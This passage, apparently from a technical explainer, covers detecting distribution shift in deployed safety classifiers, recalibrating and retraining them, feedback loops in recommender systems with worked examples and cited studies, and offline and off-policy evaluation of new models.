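4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.
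5. Label a sample of recent requests to find out whether the error rates have changed.

A common measure for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = largest value of |F_live(s) − F_ref(s)| over all scores s

F(s) is the share of requests that score s or lower, calculated separately for live traffic and the reference period. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any score. If 90% of reference requests scored 0.2 or lower but only 65% of live requests do, D is at least 0.25. Similar tests can compare embeddings, which sometimes change even when the scores don't.

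The limit in the fourth step has to allow for repeated checking. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 days, if the days are independent. One solution is to run the detector on many streams of ordinary traffic, record the highest D in each, and set the limit near the top of those values.

Another solution is a betting test. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each new score s, bets that the average score has moved away from its old value μ:

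new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(s − μ)]

The test sets the size of the bet, λ, before the score arrives. If the average hasn't changed, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however long the test runs. This guarantee requires knowing μ exactly, but in practice a team has to estimate it.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested the KS method in 800 simulated runs with four safety classifiers. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five altered sets, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or text that mixed languages. The detector raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted 86.8% of the runs as successes because the rest also had a false alarm, either before the change or in a matching stream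 with no change. With a window of 100 prompts, the detector caught the change after about 40 prompts on average.

When Leong gave both detectors the same reference scores, the KS detector took an average of 28 prompts to detect a change, and the betting test took 36. The betting test's advantage is therefore its control of false alarms. In simulations of 500 prompts, its false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when μ was known and up to 4.5% when μ was estimated from 500 scores.

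The 800 runs were an easy test because the traffic changed at a single point from entirely harmless prompts to altered ones that were mostly harmful. Harm is far rarer in live traffic. If it rose from 100 to 1,000 cases per million, D could increase by at most 0.0009, because only 0.09% of the traffic would be different. The alarm limits in one of Leong's experiments were 0.19 and 0.29, so this tenfold increase would be far too small to detect.

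A detector that accumulates evidence can find weaker changes if they last. One such detector, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal level. In another of Leong's simulations, CUSUM could detect a change affecting 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts, while the KS detector could detect only changes affecting at least 20%. Even 4% is 400 times the 0.01% prevalence in the earlier example.

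False alarms are the other difficulty. Across the four classifiers, the KS detector raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even the lowest rate would mean false alarms in about 40 streams a day, unless the team set its limit using much longer streams.

Ordinary variety in the traffic makes this worse. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new limit based on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate on such traffic hardly changed in one run but approached 100% in another.

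A change in the scores doesn't always matter, either. What usually matters is whether more or fewer requests now cross the threshold. After an upstream update, a team can estimate this by running stored harmless prompts through both versions of the model. Shire and Kim's check uses the threshold T and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores from each version:

estimated change in false positive rate = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new) / σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old) / σ_old)]

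The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, it caught 92% of the cases where the true rate had changed that much and gave false alarms in 10% of the others. A KS test caught more of these changes but gave false alarms in 46% of the other cases. A rule based on AUC caught only 2% of these changes.

The check covers harmless prompts only, so it can't directly measure a loss of recall. For that, the team needs labelled examples of harm.

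### Why confidence misleads

Monitoring average confidence requires no labels, but it can miss errors, as Sahoo and colleagues' experiment shows. A linear classifier assigns high confidence to inputs that lie far from the line separating its two classes. Noise can push a toxic comment across that line and far into the harmless side, so the classifier mislabels it with confidence as high as before.

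*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with real comments. The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from news sites, tested it on 6,500 from 2017 and compared several possible warning signs. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. Yet the classifier's average uncertainty barely changed, and the overall difference in the text was 0.08, well below the alarm limit of 0.30.

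Two kinds of monitor did raise an alarm. One tracked attacks on identity groups, which had risen by 3.3 percentage points as a share of comments, and the other tracked missed toxic comments. Xin and colleagues conclude that a team should monitor specific harms as well as overall change. However, both kinds used human annotations, and none of the monitors that could have worked without annotations raised an alarm. Live versions of the two would therefore need a steady supply of reviewed comments. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but did not test either.

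### Reweighting old data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team can estimate live performance by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble live traffic. Each example's importance weight is:

w(x) = P_live(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 90% of the harmful prompts in a safety classifier's test set are in English and 10% are in Spanish, and the classifier misses 5% of the English prompts and 20% of the Spanish ones. Its average miss rate is 6.5%. If harmful live traffic is 60% English and 40% Spanish, each English example gets a weight of 60 / 90 = 0.67 and each Spanish example a weight of 40 / 10 = 4. With these weights, the team should expect a miss rate of 11% in live use. The team can also use the same weights in training, so that errors on Spanish examples count more.

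The method makes three assumptions:

- For a given input, the chance of harm hasn't changed. Importance weights can't correct for a new policy or a new slang term.
- Every kind of live input also appears in the old data. No weight can make up for a language that the test set lacks.
- The weights are accurate. With complex inputs, teams usually estimate them by training a second model to tell old examples from live ones.

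Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this loss of precision. With 1,000 test prompts in the example, it is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 500 unweighted prompts.

### Correcting for a new class share

Under label shift, the rate at which a classifier flags traffic can be used to estimate the new prevalence. If its recall r and false positive rate f haven't changed, it flags a share q = r·p + f·(1 − p) of all traffic, where p is the prevalence. Solving for p gives:

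p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a comment filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 12.5% of comments, then 10% of comments are harmful, because (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.10. This calculation is the simplest case of black box shift estimation, which Xin and colleagues cite as a way to correct for label shift without new labels.

The formula works poorly for rare harm. In the earlier example with 10 harmful cases per million, the classifier flags about 510 conversations per million, of which 500 are false positives. If the team estimates the false positive rate at 0.049% rather than 0.05%, its estimate of prevalence doubles to about 20 per million. If it uses 0.051%, the estimate is negative. Few teams know their false positive rate that precisely, so they need random audits instead.

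Once a team knows the new prevalence, it can correct the model's probabilities. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

When prevalence falls from 100 to 10 per million, the odds that a given request is harmful fall by a factor of 10. A request that had a 16% chance of being harmful now has about a 2% chance. This correction assumes that harmful requests look the same as before, only rarer, and that the original probabilities were well calibrated.

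Correcting the probabilities leaves the requests in the same order but helps a team set the right threshold. If a team wants to block every request with more than a 1% chance of harm, it should raise its threshold on the old scores when harm becomes rarer. The same correction helps an ad ranker after a sale ends, because its old estimates would overstate the value of every click.

### Resetting the threshold

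After an upstream update, a team can often restore a classifier's false positive rate without new labels. The team runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags the desired share of them. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts in nine tests, and the average false positive rate came within 4% of its target.

The stored prompts must resemble live traffic and actually be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim added enough of the highest-scoring harmful prompts to make up 1% of the set, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

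A new threshold can't help much if the update has mixed up the order of the scores. Duan instead runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learns a formula that converts the new internal activity back to the old format, so that the old probe can be used on it. In one set of tests, this repaired all 111 damaged cases, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

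However, this method does not reliably restore the false positive rate. In all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests of one version, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5, so a team should also reset the threshold afterwards.

### Abstaining when the classifier is unsure

A classifier can also send uncertain cases to a reviewer. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing those cases. For each of a set of labelled examples, it records the probability the classifier gave to the wrong answer. It then finds a limit that 90% of these probabilities do not exceed.

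Suppose this limit is 0.3. For a new request, the method accepts every label with a probability of at least 0.7. If the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8, only that label qualifies, and the system acts on it. If it gives "harmful" 0.6 and "harmless" 0.4, neither label qualifies, and the system abstains. With a higher limit, both labels can qualify, and the system also abstains in that case.

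If live requests are like the labelled examples, the accepted labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. If live requests differ, the guarantee no longer holds, but importance weights can restore it if they are accurate and only the mix of inputs has changed.

Leong tested this correction on the four classifiers: two small ones based on the language model DeBERTa, and the larger Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows coverage before and after a switch to paraphrased harmful prompts.

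| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. Each embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so for the other three classifiers the weighting model could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. It treated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, which cancelled the correction without an error message. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this in a test with real jailbreak prompts, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

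These gains are weak evidence that the method would work in practice. All the examples that Leong used to set the limit were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so much more than the mix of inputs had changed. Some of the paraphrases counted as harmful were refusals by the model that Leong had asked to write them. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, and a system that accepted both labels every time would have 100% coverage but send every request to a reviewer. The shift detector and the abstention method were tested separately, so it is unknown how well they work together.

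### Retraining on the right examples

A classifier needs labelled examples to learn to recognise a new kind of harm; reweighting and new thresholds aren't enough. Examples from live use are especially valuable. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that three probes detected harm better in real deployments and in data from outside vendors when their training included examples from those sources. However, training on simulated responses from software tools worked almost as well as training on real ones, so not every difference between training and live data matters.

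Xin and colleagues' DriftGuard uses its monitors to decide when to retrain, then picks 800 recent labelled examples for a quick update. The planned mix is 35% toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% similar comments that attack identity groups, 25% harmless comments that it is likely to flag, and 15% comments for which its predictions are uncertain. The harmless comments are included so that the update doesn't make the classifier flag too much.

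The researchers tested this on the 2017 news comments and on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. They ran all the tests offline on fully labelled data. The false positive rates below follow from the results Xin and colleagues report.

| Test data | Recall before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News comments from 2017 | 84.5%, 87.8% | 21.5%, 21.1% |
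| DynaHate | 71.1%, 85.2% | 63%, 71% |

The smaller gain, on the news comments, is more convincing because recall rose without an increase in false positives. On DynaHate, some of the gain came from simply flagging more comments. The researchers set the updated classifier's threshold to reach 85% recall on recent data, while the old classifier kept a threshold based on its original data. The updated classifier flagged 71% of harmless comments, which would make it unusable on a real platform.

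Xin and colleagues also report that their selection worked better than a random set of 800 recent examples, balanced between toxic and harmless. Recall on the news comments was 87.8% with their selection and 85.0% with the random set. But the published figures imply that half the test comments were toxic in the first case and only a third in the second, so the two updates do not appear to have been evaluated on the same test set. Difficult examples plausibly work better than random ones, but this comparison can't establish that.

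## How a model changes the data it learns from

After release, a model causes some of the shifts in its own data. A ranker chooses what people see, which limits what they can click, and those clicks train the next version. Recommendations account for 80% of viewing hours at Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), so most of the company's evidence about its members' tastes concerns titles its own system recommended. A safety classifier also changes its data, because people change what they write after encountering it.

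### A small lead that grows

Suppose an app's users like cooking and travel videos equally, clicking on 10% of those they see of each. In the first round, the ranker shows 500 of each. By chance, cooking gets 52 clicks and travel gets 48. The ranker divides the next 1,000 showings in the ratio of the squared click counts, 52² to 48², which gives cooking 54% of them.

| Round | Cooking shown | Travel shown | Cooking clicks | Travel clicks |
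|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 540 | 460 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 580 | 420 | 58 | 42 |

Cooking's lead grew from 4 clicks to 16, and in the fourth round cooking would get about 655 of the 1,000 showings. Luck affected only the first round, since both categories got clicks on exactly 10% of their showings after that.

The lead grows because squaring gives the leader a larger share of the showings than its share of the clicks, much as a top slot attracts far more attention than the slots below it. If the ranker divided the showings in proportion to clicks, cooking's lead would stay at 52 to 48 on average, with nothing to remove it.

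A ranker that compared click rates instead of click totals would find 10% for both categories in round 2 and could correct its mistake, but only if it still showed both. If it had given every slot to cooking after round 1, because cooking's click rate was 10.4% and travel's was 9.6%, it would have collected no more data on travel and could never have corrected the 9.6%.

### When repeated retraining settles down

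Researchers call predictions that influence what they predict "performative". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that they are common when a model makes predictions about people, and that the influence is sometimes the whole purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the standard mathematical account, called performative prediction, in 2020. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that people generate while that model is in use. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data generated under the previous model:

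θ_next = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ_current)

Under some technical assumptions, this process settles on a single model if:

e < γ / β

- e is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data move, at most, when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. With a high γ, the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and so how hard new data pull on the parameters.

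Each retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most eβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges when this factor is below 1, which means the data respond weakly enough to the model compared with the curvature of the loss.

The simplest case is a model that predicts one average, such as how many minutes a day a user spends on cooking videos. Call the prediction θ. Without the ranker's influence, the average would be m. The ranker shows more cooking videos when θ is higher, so the actual average becomes m + eθ, where e is the number of minutes added per predicted minute. Retraining sets the next θ to this average.

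If m is 10 minutes and e is 0.5, the first model predicts 10, and later ones predict 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The predictions stop changing when θ = m + eθ, which gives:

θ = m / (1 − e) = 10 / 0.5 = 20

With squared-error loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is e < 1. If e were 1.2, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising until they reached a limit outside the formula, such as the length of the day.

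The condition is more useful for understanding the loop than for checking a real system. Modern neural networks generally lack the single bowl-shaped loss it assumes, and few teams could measure e. People also take time to react to a model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to cases where the response depends on the population's current state as well as on the model, and gives conditions under which retraining still settles.

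### A stable model can be a bad one

At 20 minutes, the model's predictions are perfectly accurate and retraining no longer changes them, but the user could still be better off watching only 10 minutes of cooking videos. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears their own ideas repeated back and can't tell whether those ideas make sense elsewhere.

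A stable model can even be the worst one available by the developer's own measure. Miller and colleagues prove this with a short example. With convenient numbers, every data point is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is:

loss = −θz + θ²/2

For fixed data, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 2, θ goes to 1.5, then 1.125, and converges to 0. But the data change with the model, so the loss in actual use is found by substituting z = 0.75θ into the formula, which gives −0.25θ². This loss rises from −1 at θ = 2 to its maximum of 0 at θ = 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible value of θ.

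Every step would have passed an offline test. For example, on the data collected under θ = 2, the new model with θ = 1.5 has a lower loss (−1.125) than the old one (−1). Once the new model is live and the data have changed in response, its loss rises to −0.56.

The example works only if the data react fairly strongly to the model, with e above γ/(2β), half the limit for settling. If e is below that and a further assumption about how the data respond holds, the loss in actual use is bowl-shaped, so a developer can search for its lowest point. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data react to different models, then choosing the model that should do best after the reaction. To learn how the data react, a team has to deploy noticeably different models, and some of them will be worse for users.

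### The sleep-reminder experiment

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users suggests that even a tiny change in what people see can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to reduce late-night use of the platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

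The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and, for these users, added a bonus to reminder videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus didn't guarantee that a reminder would appear, and it ended for each user as soon as one did. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from the chosen group and half from a control group. Reminders reached 18.5% of those in the chosen group and 2.3% of those in the control group.

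The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The table shows the difference between the control group and everyone assigned to the boost, including the many who never saw a reminder.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The rise in late-night use was statistically clear in all eight later weeks, but the rise in total use was borderline in several weeks and disappeared after the sixth.

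Luo and colleagues also estimate that actually receiving a reminder raised late-night use by 93% during the campaign. This figure probably exaggerates the proportional change. It is the extra use among people who received a reminder because of the boost, divided by the average use among users in general, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week.

The researchers' explanation is that the ranker had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected few responses and had little reason to change. The boost supplied the missing evidence. In their model, the ranker changes what it recommends only if:

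w × |true taste − current estimate| > d

Let w be the weight given to new evidence and d the smallest change worth making. Suppose a user's ideal feed is 30% celebrity content and the ranker's estimate is 10%. Routine data with a w of 0.1 would move the estimate by 2 percentage points. If the responses to a boosted video raise w to 0.5, the estimate would move by 10 points. If d is 5 points, only the second change is large enough to make.

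The researchers first checked that the boost's effect came through the late-night feed. They found no effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or on live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking doesn't control.

They then looked for changes in the feed. Among 38 content categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most (p < 0.001). But the changes were small. Games rose from 3.9% of recommended videos to about 4.1%. Celebrity content rose by only 1.5% of its usual share during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, which is surprisingly little if the ranker had just started to account for a preference users already had.

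Another prediction was that the feed would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the ranker's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimates match this pattern, with rises of 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups and 0.6% or less in the others. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so this test provides little support for the prediction.

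Luo and colleagues considered several other explanations. They found that people watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content (p = 0.23). If the reminders had worked as advertising for the celebrities, interest should have risen most in celebrity-related videos. The researchers attribute the increase to better matching within each category. They can't rule out that the campaign simply made people like the app more, though live-stream viewing didn't change, which counts against that explanation.

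The researchers reject novelty and persuasion as explanations because those effects should fade quickly. They reject habit because it should repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the feed, but this is their weakest argument. Someone who gets used to staying up may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at 8 p.m., perhaps more games and less news. The researchers compared feeds over whole days, so more late-night viewing could have changed the mix even if the ranker had learned nothing. Habit would also explain why late-night use stayed high for longer than total use.

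Because people were assigned at random, the campaign almost certainly increased use. The true effect may be larger than the measured one, because the control group's feeds come from a ranker trained on both groups' behaviour. The explanation is less certain, because a single boosted video is a very small cause for an effect that lasted eight weeks. A feedback loop that amplifies small leads could help to explain it. A direct test would exclude responses to boosted videos from the training data for a random half of the people who were shown those videos. If late-night use stayed high in that half too, the ranker's learning could not be the main cause.

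### Do feedback loops narrow what people consume?

Field experiments rarely last long enough to follow a feedback loop through many retrainings, so researchers often simulate it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started with the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of purchases that came from the list, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 100%.

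The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, individual shoppers' purchases became more even, with their average coefficient falling by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, purchases across all shoppers became more concentrated. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, which left overall concentration about the same as without recommendations.

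*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added music listening data from Last.fm and followed each simulation over time. At the end of two years, individual consumption was still generally more even at higher adoption rates, especially in music. But within each simulation, individual consumption became less even over time, whatever the adoption rate. The two findings are compatible because the first compares adoption rates at the same moment, while the second follows a single rate over time.

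The researchers attribute the decline over time to the feedback loop, but it also occurred when the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody followed a recommendation. Some of it must therefore come from how the simulated people choose on their own. By design, 40% of the items they consider are generally popular and another 40% are ones they have often chosen before, which creates a loop even without a recommender.

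Another weakness of the individual measure is that it covers only the items a person has bought. Someone who buys only coffee, ten times, gets the same perfect score of 0 as someone who buys ten different things once each. A lower coefficient therefore does not necessarily mean that people are discovering anything new.

The effect on overall concentration depends on the data and the recommender. With the SpectralCF recommender, the coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption. The changes were much smaller in the music data.

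Field evidence is also mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations made each person's purchases more diverse but reduced diversity across all purchases, as in the 2025 simulation. They also cite Spotify studies that found recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to.

Netflix's results look more favourable to recommenders. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of viewers' choices, checked against a randomised experiment, to estimate the effect of replacing Netflix's system. Recommending whatever is popular would cut engagement by 12%, and matrix factorisation, an older personalisation method, would cut it by 4%. Both would also make viewing much less diverse, and even random recommendations would hardly make it more diverse.

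Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. The simulations compare a recommender with people choosing for themselves, while the Netflix study compares it with other recommenders. A system can concentrate demand more than independent choice would and still spread it more widely than a bestseller list. Netflix's mature system may also resemble NeuMF more than the weaker recommenders in the simulations. Simulated shoppers never get bored, react to prices or stop using the app, so the loop may be stronger in simulations than with real people. The simulations are good evidence that a loop can concentrate demand and that the choice of algorithm matters, but weak evidence about how much this happens on any real platform.

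### Exploration and its cost

A common remedy is exploration, or showing some items that the ranker would not have chosen. In the cooking and travel example, the ranker could set aside 100 of every 1,000 showings and split them evenly between the two topics. Travel would get at least 50 showings and about five clicks per round. That is too few for a reliable estimate from one round, but the data from many rounds would show that people like travel just as much as cooking.

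Making some recommendations random makes them worse for users. According to the Netflix study, fully random recommendations would cut engagement by an estimated 16%. If the loss is proportional, making 5% of recommendations random would cut engagement by about 0.8%. The loss could be smaller, because people can skip a bad suggestion, or larger if the random items took the best slots. But 0.8% is a lot for a mature system. For example, the new model designs that Kuaishou's AI agents produced raised watch time by at most that much.

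Teams can reduce the cost by exploring only where they are uncertain. One method ranks items by the top of the plausible range for their click rate:

score = r + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Here r is the observed click rate and n is the number of showings. If cooking has a 10% click rate after 10,000 showings, its score is 10.6%. Travel, with 8% after only 100 showings, scores 13.3%, so the ranker shows travel next. As travel is shown more, its range narrows, and it keeps its place only if people click on it. This wastes fewer slots than random exploration, but the data it produces are harder to use for judging other rankers.

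Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use temporary boosts in the same way to find neglected tastes. They acknowledge a tension with their own results, since a ranker that predicts users' tastes more accurately may also keep more of them up at night.

For safety classifiers, letting suspicious content through to see what happens would put people at risk, so random audits are the safer equivalent.

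### How people adapt to safety classifiers

Unlike a ranker, which tends to reinforce its own predictions, a safety classifier tends to undermine them. Suppose a spam filter estimates what share of scam messages contain a web link. The higher the estimate, the more aggressively it blocks links, and the more scammers leave them out. This makes e negative in the earlier formula. If m is 12% and e is −0.5, successive estimates are 12%, 6%, 9% and 7.5%, and they settle at 12 / 1.5 = 8%. If scammers reacted strongly enough to push e below −1, the estimates would swing more and more widely. Even when the estimates settle, they measure only how often scammers use links, and as many scams as ever may be getting through.

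Real evasion can also be more abrupt than this. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people's data respond smoothly, whereas other models of strategic behaviour start from what people want. If a platform limits accounts to 100 messages a day, many spammers will send 99. Lowering the limit to 90 could then make all of them cut back at once, so a theory that assumes small changes cause small reactions is of little use here.

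When people adapt to a classifier, its recall in testing overstates its recall in use. Suppose 100 people each try to send something harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them, just as it did in testing. Of those 95, 35 give up and 60 try again in a different form that the classifier catches only half the time, so another 30 succeed. The classifier has now blocked 125 of 160 attempts, or 78%, and 35 of the 100 people have got through instead of 5. The new form accounts for 30 of those 35 successes but only 30 of the 125 flagged cases available for retraining, so the flagged cases understate its importance.

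People with harmless requests adapt too. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 500 people in its first month. By the next month, 200 of them have learned to word their requests differently and 100 have stopped asking. If the rest keep making the same requests, wrong blocks fall to 200, although the classifier hasn't changed. A team that counted only blocks or complaints could wrongly conclude that the classifier had become more accurate. Running the first month's requests through it again would show that it still makes the same 500 mistakes.

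Rewording also makes later versions harder to train. If harmless and malicious users both learn to avoid the same alarming words, their requests may become more alike, and a classifier retrained to catch the new wording will block more of the harmless ones. Signals that are hard to fake, such as a long account history or a verified identity, stay more reliable because people can't change them by rephrasing.

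Some people don't change their behaviour in response to a model, and those who do aren't always hostile. Nextdoor's filter for offensive comments changed what members saw but not how they behaved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes that music listeners coordinate their actions so that a recommender gives emerging artists more exposure. In the ranker's data, such a campaign could look much like an organised attempt at manipulation, since in both, people change their behaviour to influence what the model learns.

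## Testing a change before users are affected

A team can find many of a new model's faults before release by scoring it on stored data, or by running it on live traffic without acting on its output. Both methods avoid exposing users to a bad change, but they don't show how people would react to the new version. The model's effects on its own future data also appear only after release.

### Building an honest offline test

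An offline test should match the conditions after release, when the model can learn only from past data. The team therefore picks a cut-off date, trains the model on data from before that date and tests it on data from after it.

A random split lets information from the future into the training data. Suppose a song becomes a hit on March 10. If the team trains on a random 80% of all plays, the model learns from thousands of plays after that date and can easily predict the other 20%. A live ranker on the morning of March 10 would have had no data indicating that the song was about to become a hit.

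A common way to split usage data is to hold out each person's last action for testing and train the model on the rest. This keeps each person's actions in order, but the training data can still include events that happened after the ones used for testing. If Ana last used the service in January and Ben last used it in June, the team tests the model on Ana's January choice after training it on what Ben did in spring. Mancino and colleagues found that research papers can use similar names for splits that create different test conditions, so the name alone doesn't show whether a test is sound.

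Later information can also enter through the model's inputs, even when the team has split the data correctly. For example, a film's view count might include views from after the recommendation. Data cleaning can distort a test too. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) cites research on the common practice of dropping users with few recorded actions, which can make results look better because algorithms do worse on those users.

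Splitting the data by person can also help with safety classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They included only people whose exchanges had never appeared in training, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. But they used the same exchanges both to choose the weights for the two parts of their combined classifier and to report its results. This probably made little difference, because equal weights worked almost as well.

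A team also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that every new version should handle correctly. For Claude Fable, it might include the question about giraffes that the launch classifier blocked. Because the cases stay the same, the team can compare versions directly and notice when an old fault returns.

A fixed regression set gradually stops resembling live traffic, so the team should also label a fresh random sample before each release. If a new version passes the regression set but does badly on the fresh sample, either the traffic has changed or the developers have fitted the model too closely to the old cases. When harm is rare, a random sample contains very few harmful cases, so it mainly measures false positives.

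A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 400 harmful cases, and each version truly catches 90% of such harm. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will typically appear to catch about 93%. If the team released that version, it would still catch only about 90%.

Once a case has entered the training data, the team should stop using it to estimate error rates. If a bounty hunter reports a missed request and the team trains on it, the next version may block that request but still miss similar ones, so the team needs to test new variations. The original can stay on a separate list of old faults to check. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and they replaced four of their eight target questions between rounds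 of human testing.

### Estimating a new ranker from old logs

A log shows how people responded to the old ranker's choices. Off-policy estimation uses those responses to predict how a different ranker would perform. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring, has four steps:

1. While the old ranker is live, log each item it shows, the situation, the probability of showing that item and whether the user clicked.
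2. Calculate the probability that the new ranker would show the same item in the same situation.
3. Divide the new probability by the old one to get a weight.
4. Multiply each click by its weight, add up the results and divide by the number of showings.

As a formula:

estimated click rate = (1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here n is the number of showings, r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and π(a | x) is a ranker's probability of showing item a in situation x. The correction for position bias in an earlier section works in much the same way, but replaces π_old with the probability that a user looked at a slot.

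Suppose the old ranker shows item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time, and the new one would show each 50% of the time.

| | Showings | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 900 | 90 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 50 |
| Item B | 100 | 20 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | | 150 |

The estimate for the new ranker is (90 × 0.5/0.9 + 20 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = 15%, compared with 11% in the log. This makes sense because people click on A 10% of the time and on B 20% of the time, so an even mix should get 15%.

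The method requires some randomness in the old ranker. If the ranker always shows its top-scoring item, every other item has zero probability of being shown, and the log contains no evidence about it. The random exploration described in the previous section supplies that evidence, though it makes some recommendations worse for users. The method also assumes that showing an item doesn't change what people do later, so it can't predict the effects of a feedback loop.

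### Rare actions and three remedies

The estimate becomes unstable when the new ranker favours items that the old one rarely showed. Suppose the old ranker had shown B only 1% of the time. The log would contain about 10 showings of B and two clicks on it, and each click would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. One click more or less would move the estimate by 5 percentage points, to 20% or 10%. The chance that none of the 10 users would click on B is about one in nine, and the estimate would then fall to 5%.

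The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, is about 2 percentage points in the first example and about 7 in the second. To match the precision of testing the new ranker on real users, the team would need about four times as many logged showings in the first example and nearly 40 times as many in the second.

Whole lists are even harder to evaluate from logs. There are more than 60 billion billion ways to choose and order 10 items from 100, so a log will rarely contain the exact list that a new ranker would show. Specialised estimators avoid needing an exact match by assuming that each item contributes separately to the value of a list.

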